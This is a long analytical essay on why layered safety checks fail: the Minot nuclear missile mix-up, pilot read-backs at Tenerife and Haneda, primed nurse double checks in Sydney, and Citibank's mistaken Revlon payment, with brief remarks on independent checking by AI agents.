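The team opened the shelter at 8:49 a.m. and had the pylon out about 22 minutes later, though a full check of a shelter should take about 45 minutes. One member of the team saw nobody using a flashlight or a checklist at the pylon, so he asked a colleague whether it was "good to go" and, by his account, the colleague said it was. Others disputed who should have done the inspection. One airman, new to the job, told Raaberg that his role was to open the doors and that nobody had asked him to inspect anything.

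Meanwhile, a supervisor in the handling section had phoned the chief of the maintenance bay to confirm which pylons were moving. She told him that one of them had never been through her shop and wasn't ready, and he promised to get back to her. The first schedule he opened didn't list the pylon, which supported her account. But when he called the team at the shelter, its leader told him that he was looking at the wrong schedule. He then found the pylon on another schedule and on a whiteboard in the section, and took no further action. Both entries came from the same faulty slides. The bay chief's information was better because she knew what work her people had and hadn't done. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if the supervisor had called her back.

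Minot's munitions control centre could also have caught the error. Its software recorded which pylons still held warheads, and the record for this one was correct. But the controller approved the move without checking the record, and testified that nobody had trained him to check it.

The bomber stood overnight at Minot with the warheads under its left wing. The next morning its radar navigator inspected a single missile, under the right wing, and found the inert payload he expected. He told investigators that he had been trained to do only a spot check. A random pick from the 12 missiles would have given him an even chance of finding a live one. Checking one missile on each pylon would have revealed the problem, because all six on the left were live. Barksdale had also sent the smallest crew allowed for the flight, so there weren't two weapons-qualified navigators to do the inspection together.

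The B-52 landed at Barksdale at 11:23 and sat there for about nine hours without a special guard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) describes how a five-person munitions team came to unload it that evening, expecting a routine job. One of them noticed something odd about the left pylon and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through the window and found a warhead. The team checked the other missiles, reported the discovery and secured the area until guards arrived.

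At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), a general testified that the weapons had been secure and in the hands of airmen throughout. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, pointed out that nobody had noticed they were missing for more than 36 hours. The bomber's crew couldn't have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they might have dropped them without knowing they were nuclear.

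The two-person rule probably could not have prevented this. Several people were in the shelter together, so the pylon's removal was not the result of someone being alone with it. The stricter protections for nuclear weapons also apply only where people know one is present. Once everyone thought the load was inert, nobody had a reason to mark out a no-lone zone around the aircraft or post the usual guards.

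### How the checks wore down

The problem went beyond a few careless people. The Defense Science Board found that crews and managers had been simplifying the procedures for years, without proper review above the local wing. Raaberg also recommended disciplinary action. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their positions and temporarily took 90 people off nuclear duties.

The breakout crew was meant to finish its check before anything else happened in the shelter, but to save time, crews had got used to connecting the tow vehicle while the check was still going on. This makes the check much less effective. If the pylon is already on the trailer and the driver is waiting, stopping the work holds everybody up, and it is easy to assume that a check in progress will turn out fine.

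The markings on inert pylons had also shrunk. Crews had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 Minot used letter-sized sheets of paper. The properly prepared pylon had two sheets reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", and the live one had none. Surveillance cameras photographed both on the way to the aircraft, and Raaberg found it baffling that nobody noticed the difference. It was easy to miss because the system marked the harmless load, so the only warning of a live one was the absence of a sign.

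Crews had also stopped signing for the weapons. In the past, each group that took over a weapon checked the serial numbers and signed a formal document. The Air Force still did this for the warheads of land-based missiles but had dropped it for bomber weapons, on the grounds that these left storage only for exercises on the base. Signatures alone might not have prevented the flight. The nurses in Copenhagen ticked boxes for many checks that nobody had said aloud, and a crew chief can sign a form without checking the weapon. A serial number check is harder to fake, at least if people read the numbers off the missile instead of copying them from the schedule.

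The checklists required the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the other crews the board talked to didn't think this meant a physical check. An airman who saw the missiles listed as inert on the schedule could honestly believe that he had verified the payload.

The board noted that the same checklist applied whatever was in the missile, though it considered whether the crews at Minot might have taken more care with weapons they knew to be live. A crew that skips the payload check whenever it expects an inert payload will miss any warhead loaded by mistake.

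Inspectors missed all of this. The board found that readiness inspections required little of units, sometimes only that they prepare one aircraft. Raaberg reviewed 12 major inspections of Minot's bomb wing since 1996 and found no clear warning. He also reported that units knew when inspectors were coming and trained an "A Team" to meet them, keeping the "B Team" out of sight when possible. Inspectors therefore saw the best a unit could do with notice, which is weak evidence of how it worked on an ordinary day.

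The one surprise test was in June 2007, when evaluators watched a two-person crew open a nuclear shelter and check the missiles. The crew failed. A sergeant from that crew was doing the same job on the day the live pylon left its shelter. The failure looks more ominous now than it would have in June, because some crews always fail. Still, the test exposed the weakness that mattered two months later, and Raaberg wanted the Air Force to consider bringing back surprise inspections.

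### Whether more checks can make things worse

Three years before the flight, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that extra safeguards can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned against putting more guards at nuclear sites, the most tempting response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. He gave three reasons why this could backfire. The first is common-mode error, where a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an extra guard who is secretly working for thieves can disable the others. The second is shirking, where each person does less because others are there to do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people feel safer and so take more risks.

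Engineers can often treat a machine's backup parts as independent, but people notice what their colleagues are doing and adjust. Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) observed that the same problem comes up whenever someone has to decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task, not only guarding.

The usual argument for several checks relies on multiplying each checker's chance of a miss, which is valid only if the misses are unrelated. Suppose a live pylon is about to leave and each of four checkers has a one in ten chance of missing it. If their misses are unrelated, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. But suppose that, one time in a hundred, they all have the same reason not to look, such as a schedule that lists the pylon as inert. All four will then miss it slightly more than one time in a hundred, or about 100 times as often.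 A fifth checker who trusts the same schedule would make almost no difference, and neither would another AI checker that misses the same errors as the others.

Minot fits this pattern well, since the people who moved and flew the pylon all expected an inert load. Their shared expectation explains why four checks gave so little protection, but it doesn't show that three would have been safer, because the extra checks didn't cause the scheduling error.

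The extra records are a better example of redundancy doing harm. The supervisor who took the bay chief's warning started with a schedule that supported it. If that had been the only schedule, he would probably have stopped the move. But he had several documents to choose from, and the ones that matched each other all contained the same copied mistake.

Sagan himself has put more weight on shirking. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a book about nuclear accidents, he wrote that nobody double-checked the missiles because "everyone assumed someone else would do it". Raaberg similarly wrote that "they all assumed the other was doing their job", but he was describing how the squadron planned and scheduled its work. There is some evidence of shirking at the shelter too. Witnesses said that tow drivers working alongside the breakout crew sometimes skipped their own check, as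 long as they confirmed that the breakout crew had done it.

The navigator's spot check is harder to explain this way. He said he was checking as he had learned to, and others in his squadron described the same habit. Raaberg traced it to training at Barksdale, where instructors at each stage assumed that crews had learned to inspect missiles at another stage. The instructors were also leaving a job to each other, but they had done so long before anyone loaded the bomber.

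The evidence for overcompensation is weak. The published testimony doesn't show that people took more risks because they knew there were other checks. The Defense Science Board gave a more ordinary explanation for the complacency, which was that B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission and had come to treat it as an exercise in taking weapons out, loading them, unloading them and putting them back. People can become careless about a job like that even if they are the only ones checking.

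*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer model of a simple security system and found a similar ranking. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as guards were added, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation didn't make the system backfire. The model was built on Sagan's assumptions, though, so it shows what would follow if they were true but isn't evidence of how real guards behave.

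The main difficulty with using Minot as an argument against redundancy is that an additional check caught the error. The munitions team at Barksdale was another group checking the same missiles. They had the same false expectation as everyone before them, and they found the warheads because they looked. If the Air Force had dropped that check as superfluous, the warheads might have gone into storage as inert payloads.

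It probably also helped that the team came from another base. Raaberg thought that Barksdale's maintenance staff, who all worked from a common schedule, would easily have caught Minot's scheduling error. He also thought that one of Minot's own bomber crews would have prevented the flight, because Minot had trained them to check each missile. The flight combined Minot's scheduling with a Barksdale aircrew, so it had neither safeguard. The useful redundancy here was a check of the missile itself by people with different habits, since more people reading the same schedule would have added very little.

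After the flight, the Defense Science Board wanted to bring back signed transfers with serial numbers and to store nuclear and non-nuclear missiles separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force changed its rules to forbid storing the two together and to require placards on all non-nuclear weapons. Separate storage is the more robust change because it makes crews less likely to take the wrong pylon, even when nobody is paying attention.

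Raaberg also proposed that the squadron keep its maintenance schedule in a single document, limit who could change it, and have crews run a radiation detector over every missile leaving the storage area. The detector's reading wouldn't depend on what anyone had written on a whiteboard, but it would help only if someone made sure that crews used it. Crews at Minot could already identify a warhead quickly and reliably by looking through the window with a flashlight.

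## Read-back in air traffic control and hospitals

At Minot, people passed on a mistaken belief about the missiles, and hardly anyone who might have corrected it heard it in time. Pilots and air traffic controllers use read-backs to catch misunderstandings early. The pilot repeats each important instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. Hospitals borrowed the routine for test results and drug orders given by telephone. A read-back takes seconds and catches many errors, but it is less reliable when someone repeats the right words and misunderstands them. Before the runway collisions at Tenerife in 1977 and Haneda in 2024, the crews repeated their instructions more or less correctly and then went where they had no permission to go.

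### From instruction to correction

A controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and gives it an instruction or permission, called a clearance. The pilot repeats the critical parts and adds the call sign, which is called the read-back. The controller compares the read-back with the clearance, a step known as the hearback, and corrects any mismatch. Controllers usually don't comment on a correct read-back, so pilots take silence, or a message about something else, as approval.

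The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires pilots to read back the parts of a message that affect safety. These include the route and any clearance to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of a runway. They also include the runway in use, altitudes, headings, speeds, altimeter settings and the code that identifies the aircraft on radar. The controller must listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once.

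*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) uses the example of a controller who tells AirCarrier 123 to descend to 11,000 feet. Here are four ways that exchange could go wrong.

| Controller means | Controller says | Reply | What a comparison of the words shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet | "10,000", from flight 123 | Wrong number |
| 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet | "11,000", from flight 132 | Wrong aircraft |
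| 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet | "Roger", from a pilot who heard 10,000 | Nothing, because there is no read-back |
| 10,000 feet | 11,000 feet | "11,000", from flight 123 | A perfect match, though the instruction was wrong |

In the last case the pilot has correctly repeated the controller's mistake, which the controller can catch only by comparing the read-back with the intended altitude instead of the spoken one. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check read-backs against the flight strip, the written record of what each aircraft should be doing. That works only if the record is right. One controller gave an aircraft a clearance to 14,000 feet meant for another, and also entered the wrong altitude in the aircraft's data block, its label on the radar screen. As with the copied schedules at Minot, the two records agreed because they contained the same mistake. A read-back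 also won't reveal that the controller's plan is unsafe, for example because another aircraft is already at 10,000 feet.

### What the tapes show

In the 1990s, researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration measured how well the read-back routine worked by listening to recordings of ordinary radio traffic. This is a better test than most checks get, because the errors were real and former controllers and pilots reviewed the tapes for both the errors that controllers had caught and those they had missed.

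*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft flying between airports. In 47 hours of tape, controllers gave 3,576 clearances and pilots made 27 read-back errors, three of which (11%) controllers missed. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered aircraft near airports, where controllers missed a much larger share of errors. In 48 hours, pilots made 81 read-back errors in response to 9,409 messages, and controllers left 32 (40%) uncorrected. Pilots got less than 1% of messages wrong in both studies.

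Cardosi and colleagues report that, in companion studies, tower controllers, who handle the runways, corrected 63% of wrong read-backs, and ground controllers, who direct taxiing aircraft, corrected 50%. Their overall average of 66% gives the four settings equal weight, so it isn't the chance that a controller will catch a randomly chosen error.

The high score between airports is also uncertain because it is based on only 27 errors. The true miss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. Controllers may have noticed some of the errors they left uncorrected and decided that those errors didn't matter. Still, at the rates on the tapes, an uncorrected error occurred about twice every three hours on an approach frequency and about once every 16 hours between airports.

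Controllers on the approach tapes caught some kinds of error far more often than others.

| Information the pilot got wrong | Errors | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 29 | 16 |
| Radio frequency | 21 | 5 |
| Altitude | 14 | 3 |
| Speed | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers did better with altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones again and again. An unusual altitude would sound wrong in itself, whereas almost any heading is plausible. If that is the reason, controllers were partly checking read-backs against what was normal at their airport, not only against what they had just said.

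Pilots generally made more read-back errors when messages were longer. Between airports, clearances with at least five pieces of information made up 4% of the total but led to 26% of the read-back errors. Near airports, the error rate rose from 0.7% for messages with one piece of information to 3.6% for those with five, but fell again for longer messages. Pilots often expect these longer messages because they contain routine landing instructions.

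Pilots also often left out part or all of the read-back, which gave controllers less to check. They read back 71% of clearances in full between airports and 60% near them. US practice at the time encouraged pilots to read back key information, but they sometimes replied "roger" or "good day" instead, especially on a busy frequency. In one incident, a crew asked to fly directly to a radio beacon. The controller answered "unable", the captain heard "when able", and the first officer replied with only the flight number. A read-back of four or five words would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

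### Hearing what one expects

More than 99% of the read-backs a controller hears are correct. Controllers come to expect this, which makes a wrong read-back hard to notice. For the same reason, a nurse who asks "antibiotics given?" tends to hear a yes. In one exchange on the en route tapes, a controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, and the pilot read back "two thousand". The controller's next message gave the local altimeter setting and did not correct the error.

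A controller who catches one error in a read-back can still miss another. Another pilot on those tapes read back both the speed and the altimeter setting incorrectly. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed, which was 100 knots too high. In an incident report, a controller and a trainee corrected one wrong altitude in a read-back and missed another. Perhaps correcting one error made them feel that they had finished checking.

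Investigators have seen the same thing in serious incidents. In one incident in Japan, a crew wrongly believed that they could enter a runway, and the controller did not correct their read-back. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought this was probably partly because the read-back was unclear, the controller was listening over a loudspeaker without a headset, and she assumed that the crew had repeated her instructions correctly.

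Pilots, too, sometimes hear what they expect instead of what the controller said. One captain had been told to expect runway 18R and apparently received a clearance for 18L, but read back 18R. Read-backs are best suited to catching this kind of error, because the controller knows which runway the clearance named. Of the 386 incident reports that Cardosi and colleagues studied, 13% cited pilots' expectations as a cause, 15% cited similar call signs and 11% cited the controller's workload. These percentages don't measure how common each cause is overall, because people mostly file reports after errors that have consequences.

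Because telling people to pay attention doesn't help much, Cardosi and colleagues recommend changes that make mismatches easier to hear or less likely to arise. Controllers should stress anything that differs from what the pilot was told to expect, put no more than four instructions in one message, and speak slowly. In a laboratory test, pilots got wrong or asked to hear again 5% of instructions spoken at 156 words a minute and 12% at 210.

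Some pilots who are unsure what they heard read back their best guess and rely on the controller to correct it. Sagan worried about this kind of shirking, in which each party leaves the job to the other. It is also unreliable, because controllers miss between one in nine and one in two wrong read-backs. Cardosi wants pilots to ask the controller to repeat the message instead, and points out that every request to "say again" prevents a possible error from reaching the controller.

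### The same words with two meanings

A pilot and controller can agree on a number but understand it to mean different things. In one incident, a busy controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the aircraft was turning from a heading of 310, but it was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and it came too close to another aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that pilots say what a number refers to, as in "climbing to 230".

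A more complicated misunderstanding led to the deadliest accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same foggy runway at Tenerife. A KLM jet stood at one end while a Pan Am jet was still taxiing along the runway towards it. The KLM crew told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their route clearance, and the controller gave it to them. A route clearance tells a crew where to fly once they are in the air and isn't permission to take off, but this one included the words "right turn after take-off".

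The KLM co-pilot read back the main points of the route and then added, "We are now at take-off". This wasn't a standard phrase. The controller understood it to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, but it could also mean that the aircraft was taking off. The captain had already begun to accelerate during the read-back.

The controller answered "OK" and, after a short pause, told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off and wait for a call. At that moment the Pan Am crew, alarmed by the exchange, radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, so the KLM crew heard the "OK" clearly but the rest of the controller's message through a loud squeal. The collision killed 583 people. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Bürki-Cohen, 1995) describes one aircraft taxiing down the runway while the other made an unauthorized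 take-off.

At Tenerife, the phrase the crew added to the read-back was the only sign that the captain thought he could take off, and the controller might have stopped him by asking what it meant. But the read-back itself covered the route, while the crew had misunderstood whether they could take off. The captain also hadn't waited for the controller's correction, so it came too late to be reliable. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "take-off" to giving or cancelling permission to take off, and had controllers and pilots say "departure" otherwise.

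At Haneda airport in Tokyo on 2 January 2024, the read-back was better, but a collision still followed. A transcript published by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, shows that the crew of a coast guard aircraft called the tower at 17:45:11, and the controller replied, "No.1, taxi to holding point C5". A holding point is a marked place where aircraft wait before entering the runway. The crew answered, "Taxi to holding point C5 JA722A No.1, Thank you". They had repeated the instruction, the place and the number, and given their full call sign, so the controller had nothing to correct.

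The coast guard aircraft then went past the holding point and stopped on the runway, where a landing Japan Airlines jet hit it. All 379 people on the jet escaped, but five of the six in the coast guard aircraft died.

"Number one" meant that the aircraft was first in line to depart. According to a newspaper account relayed by BNN Bloomberg (2024), the crew may have taken it as a sign that they could enter the runway, and the captain maintained that he had permission to do so. According to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Mistaking 'Number One' for 'Takeoff Clearance'*, the crew believed that they could take off. The transcript contains no permission to enter the runway or to take off. In December 2024, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) still called for further fact-finding and analysis.

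The read-back would have sounded the same whether the captain thought he had to stop at C5 or could roll past it. The controller had cleared the Japan Airlines jet to land 15 seconds before the coast guard crew first called the tower. If the crew weren't yet listening to that frequency, they missed a message that would have contradicted their belief that they could roll past C5.

Exact repetition can even be falsely reassuring. In another case in Japan, a controller told an aircraft waiting beside a runway to hold, but the crew thought they were to hold on the runway itself. Their read-back used a phrase that had once been the US instruction for doing that, but the controller didn't know this. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the controller probably assumed the crew had understood, partly because the read-back contained the same words as the instruction.

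### Telephoned test results

Hospital laboratories telephone the wards when a test result needs urgent attention, and whoever answers can easily mishear a name or a number. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested the read-back method pilots use at three health care organizations. Laboratory staff asked each person they called to repeat the message, and found and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Doctors had the highest error rate, with six errors in 95 calls.

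Asking for the repetition and listening to it added an average of 12.8 seconds to a call. Over 822 calls, that is a little under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected. The time seems well spent for results urgent enough to need a telephone call, even if only a few of the 29 errors would have affected a patient's treatment.

The count includes only errors that somebody noticed during the call, so it can't give the miss rate. The air traffic researchers could calculate theirs because they had tapes. If laboratory staff missed a third of wrong repetitions, as controllers did on average, there would have been about 44 errors in the 822 calls. The true number may be quite different, since a technician on the telephone usually has less to attend to than a controller handling a dozen aircraft. The 3.5% error rate also doesn't show that hospital staff are worse listeners than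 pilots, who read back less than 1% of messages incorrectly. A call may contain a name, a record number and several results, while pilots are used to a small set of standard phrases.

US hospitals also use read-back for spoken drug orders. A 2006 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a rule from the country's main hospital accreditation body. Under this rule, the person taking an order writes it down in full or types it into a computer, reads it back from there and gets confirmation from the person who gave it. This improves on the pilots' version because the nurse reads out the text that staff will later act on, so the check covers errors of writing as well as hearing. A pilot can repeat a radio frequency correctly and then dial in the wrong one, as happened on the approach tapes.

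The same article describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it is related to penicillin and staff stopped it, presumably because the patient was allergic to penicillin. A nurse could have read that order back perfectly without noticing the problem. A check against the patient's allergy record would have been much more likely to catch it.

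### When repetition adds information

AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)* describes the hospital routine as confirming that the receiver has received and understood the message. Repeating a message is good evidence that the receiver received it, but it is evidence of understanding only if someone who had misunderstood would have said something different.

Suppose that pilots misunderstand one instruction in 100, and that 90% of those misunderstandings change what the pilot says. With a controller who catches every wrong read-back, the chance that a misunderstanding remains after an unchallenged read-back falls from 1% to about 0.1%. With a controller who misses 40% of them, as on the approach tapes, it falls only to about 0.5%. For a misunderstanding that leaves the words unchanged, like the one at Haneda, it doesn't fall at all, however carefully the controller listens. In general,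 if p is the share of instructions that pilots misunderstand, d the share of misunderstandings that change the read-back and m the controller's miss rate, the remaining chance is

p[1 − d(1 − m)] / [1 − pd(1 − m)].

Standard phrases raise d as long as both sides attach the same meaning to them. Where they might not, it helps if the receiver describes the intended action instead of repeating the message. "Entering runway 34R" would have alerted the controller at Haneda immediately. Similarly, if a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" and it replies that it will clean up old branches, the user learns almost nothing. A plan that lists the branches it will delete, and shows that they are on the shared server, lets the user see what the agent intends to do and object if it is wrong.

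The listener also needs something to compare the read-back with other than their memory of what they said, such as a flight strip or an allergy record. That source must not contain the same mistake as the original instruction.

Finally, the receiver has to wait for the sender to confirm the read-back. The hospital rule requires this confirmation, so a nurse who hears nothing knows the check is unfinished. In air traffic control, silence may mean that the controller has checked the read-back or that they were busy talking to somebody else, and the pilot can't tell which.

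## Second signatures in hospitals and banks

A read-back shows whether a message got through. For some steps that are hard to undo, such as giving morphine to a child or wiring a large sum out of a bank, a second person also has to examine the work and sign for it. The second signature is supposed to record that two people looked and agreed, but on the wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, one nurse had usually told the other what to find. At Citibank in August 2020, three people approved a payment that they had all misunderstood in the same way.

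### One dose, checked two ways

Suppose a doctor orders a drug at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg, and the vial holds 50 mg per millilitre. The right dose is 180 mg, or 3.6 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, works out 315 mg and draws up 6.3 ml.

In a primed check, the second nurse hears the answer before calculating it. The first nurse holds out the syringe and says, "Fifteen per kilo, 21 kilos, so 6.3 ml. Can you check it?" The second nurse multiplies 15 by 21, divides by 50, gets 6.3 and signs. The arithmetic is right, but one of the numbers used in it is wrong, so the child gets nearly twice the right dose.

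In an independent check, the second nurse starts with only the chart and the vial, reads the weight as 12 kg, calculates a dose of 3.6 ml, and only then looks at the syringe. The two nurses' answers differ, so they have to find out why. Designers of checking agents similarly have to decide whether to hide the first agent's reasoning from the checker.

Independent checks don't catch every error. If someone weighed the child in pounds and wrote 26 in the kilogram column, both nurses will work out 7.8 ml, even if neither sees the other's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes between errors that start with one person, such as a miscalculation, and errors that start in the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. Two people rarely make the same random slip, but a confusing label can mislead them both.

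### What nurses did when researchers watched

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues sent trained observers to follow 298 nurses on nine wards of the Sydney hospital. The observers recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children and how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the record of it with the child's chart. This method finds many errors that incident reports miss.

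Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. It set out the steps and barred nurses from sharing details beforehand. Nurses followed it for 36 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and for the other 231 they left out a step or did no second check at all. Sharing a single detail was enough to make a check primed, so some of the primed checks may have been partly independent.

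| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that got a second check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds of an error, with a second check | 11% lower, not significant | 29% lower |

The error rates look high partly because Westbrook and colleagues counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. One dose could have several errors. About 11% of doses that got a required check had errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm.

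Where policy required a second check, the check made no detectable difference. It may still have had a small effect, because only 231 doses went without a full second check and the 95% confidence interval for the odds of an error runs from 35% lower to 21% higher.

Priming doesn't seem to explain why optional checks were associated with fewer errors when mandatory ones weren't, because nurses rarely did the optional checks independently either (7 out of 416). The reason for asking may matter more. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests that many of them asked because they were unsure. An unsure nurse wants to find out whether the dose is right, rather than just get a signature for a form. Careful nurses may also both make fewer errors and ask for more checks. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for experience, interruptions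 and multitasking, but did not measure how careful each nurse was.

On average, a second check took 6.4 minutes of the checking nurse's time. Across the hospital, required checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost around A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, suggests why priming is so common. Nurses needed two signatures, and a primed check was a practical way to get them. The researchers called the result "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts and had been right on Wednesday. That nurse will nearly always be correct, as will a controller who assumes that a read-back is accurate.

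Unclear rules may be part of the reason nurses don't check independently. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?" But the Sydney policy explained independence in detail and nurses still didn't check independently, so better wording is unlikely to be enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found practical obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available.

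### What independence adds

Nurses so rarely do independent double checks that observing wards can't show whether the practice works. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial that Westbrook's group published in March 2026, tested it in simulations. Pairs drawn from 82 nurses at two children's hospitals prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with single checks and sometimes with independent double checks.

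Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double checks caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have missed only about 11% of the errors instead of 22%.

Some of that gap is probably due to errors that are hard for anybody to spot. Another cause is social loafing, which is what psychologists call the kind of shirking that worried Sagan. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking did not significantly improve their results (they caught 73% of errors with single checks and 67% with double checks), but experienced nurses improved from 63% to 83%.

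Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article arguing against mandatory double checks, adds that most of the nurses thought independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

### Fewer checks, for fewer drugs

The wider evidence is limited. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality, according to a summary by Halligan and colleagues. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether staff did the checks.

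ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* replied that the review showed a shortage of good studies, and that hospitals should keep using double checks judiciously. ISMP's guidance cites studies in which an independent check caught up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% figures come from pharmacy work. In a simulation cited in the same guidance, emergency and critical care nurses caught 33% of dosing errors with a double check and 9% without. A ward that uses double checks will therefore probably catch less than 95% of its errors.

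In Pharmacy Times' *Implement These 3 Targeted Best Practices*, ISMP advises hospitals to limit independent double checks to selected drugs with the greatest risk of error, such as chemotherapy, heparin and opioid infusions, and intravenous insulin. ISMP considers bedside barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right patient, drug and dose. It would rather have the second nurse check how a colleague has programmed an infusion pump.

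ISMP also advises hospitals to decide what each check should catch. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all calculate or confirm a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, while nobody checks whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having someone compare the order with the treatment protocol would help much more than having another person recalculate the surface area. Specific instructions also help. In another simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses using a checklist caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when the list prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it didn't.

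English hospitals require far more double checks than this. Of the 82 policies, 78% required them for all medicines given to children and 77% for intravenous medicines. Halligan and colleagues think hospitals may have added drugs to the list one at a time, each after a local error. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year programme that is developing a safe way for one nurse to check medicines alone, and will test whether cutting double checks saves money without harming more patients.

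### Citibank's three approvals

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. They then had to divert the principal (the borrowed money) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

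Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, explained in a February 2021 ruling how the payment went wrong. Citibank required three people to approve it, a procedure it called six-eye review. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. To keep the principal in the bank, they needed to enter the wash account in three fields.

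| Field in Flexcube | What it needed | What staff entered |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Wash account | Wash account |
| Front | Wash account | Nothing |
| Fund | Wash account | Nothing |

The bank's manual listed all three fields, but each of the three people believed the first was enough. The screen displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not the amount. The interest was meant to leave the bank, so the warning would have been accurate for a correct payment too. The three went ahead, and Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money along with the interest.

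The bank discovered the mistake the next day. Even then, the manager who had approved the payment thought that the software had malfunctioned.

Dickinson Law calls this a "fat finger" mistake, which usually means a typing slip. A second person might well have caught a mistyped digit, but here all three people read the entry correctly and misunderstood what it would do. The request for final approval also primed the manager by noting that the principal was set to wash. Leaving out the note probably wouldn't have helped, though, because the manager would have looked at the same field and drawn the same conclusion.

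Comparing the screen with the manual would have exposed the error, but people seldom look up something they think they already know. The total the bank expected to pay would have been a better reference, because nobody needed to understand Flexcube to use it. Citibank meant to send $7.8 million and was about to send roughly $900 million. If the approval screen had shown those two figures side by side, any of the three could have seen that something was badly wrong without knowing what. A fixed check could have compared the figures automatically and blocked the payment.

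This works only if the expected total comes from the payment instructions. If Flexcube had calculated it from the same faulty entry, the two figures would have matched. The outgoing total also has to reflect what the software will do. People could tell very little about the effect from the setting on the approval screen, as with the volume's ID number at PocketOS.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. The payment was irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because Citibank couldn't restore the earlier state without help from the lenders or a court.

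### Not looking, and looking with the same belief

The Sydney nurses and the Citibank approvers needed different remedies. A nurse checking a colleague's answer may do better without hearing it first. The Citibank approvers could have worked in separate rooms and still approved the payment, because they all held the same false belief. They needed information that didn't depend on that belief.

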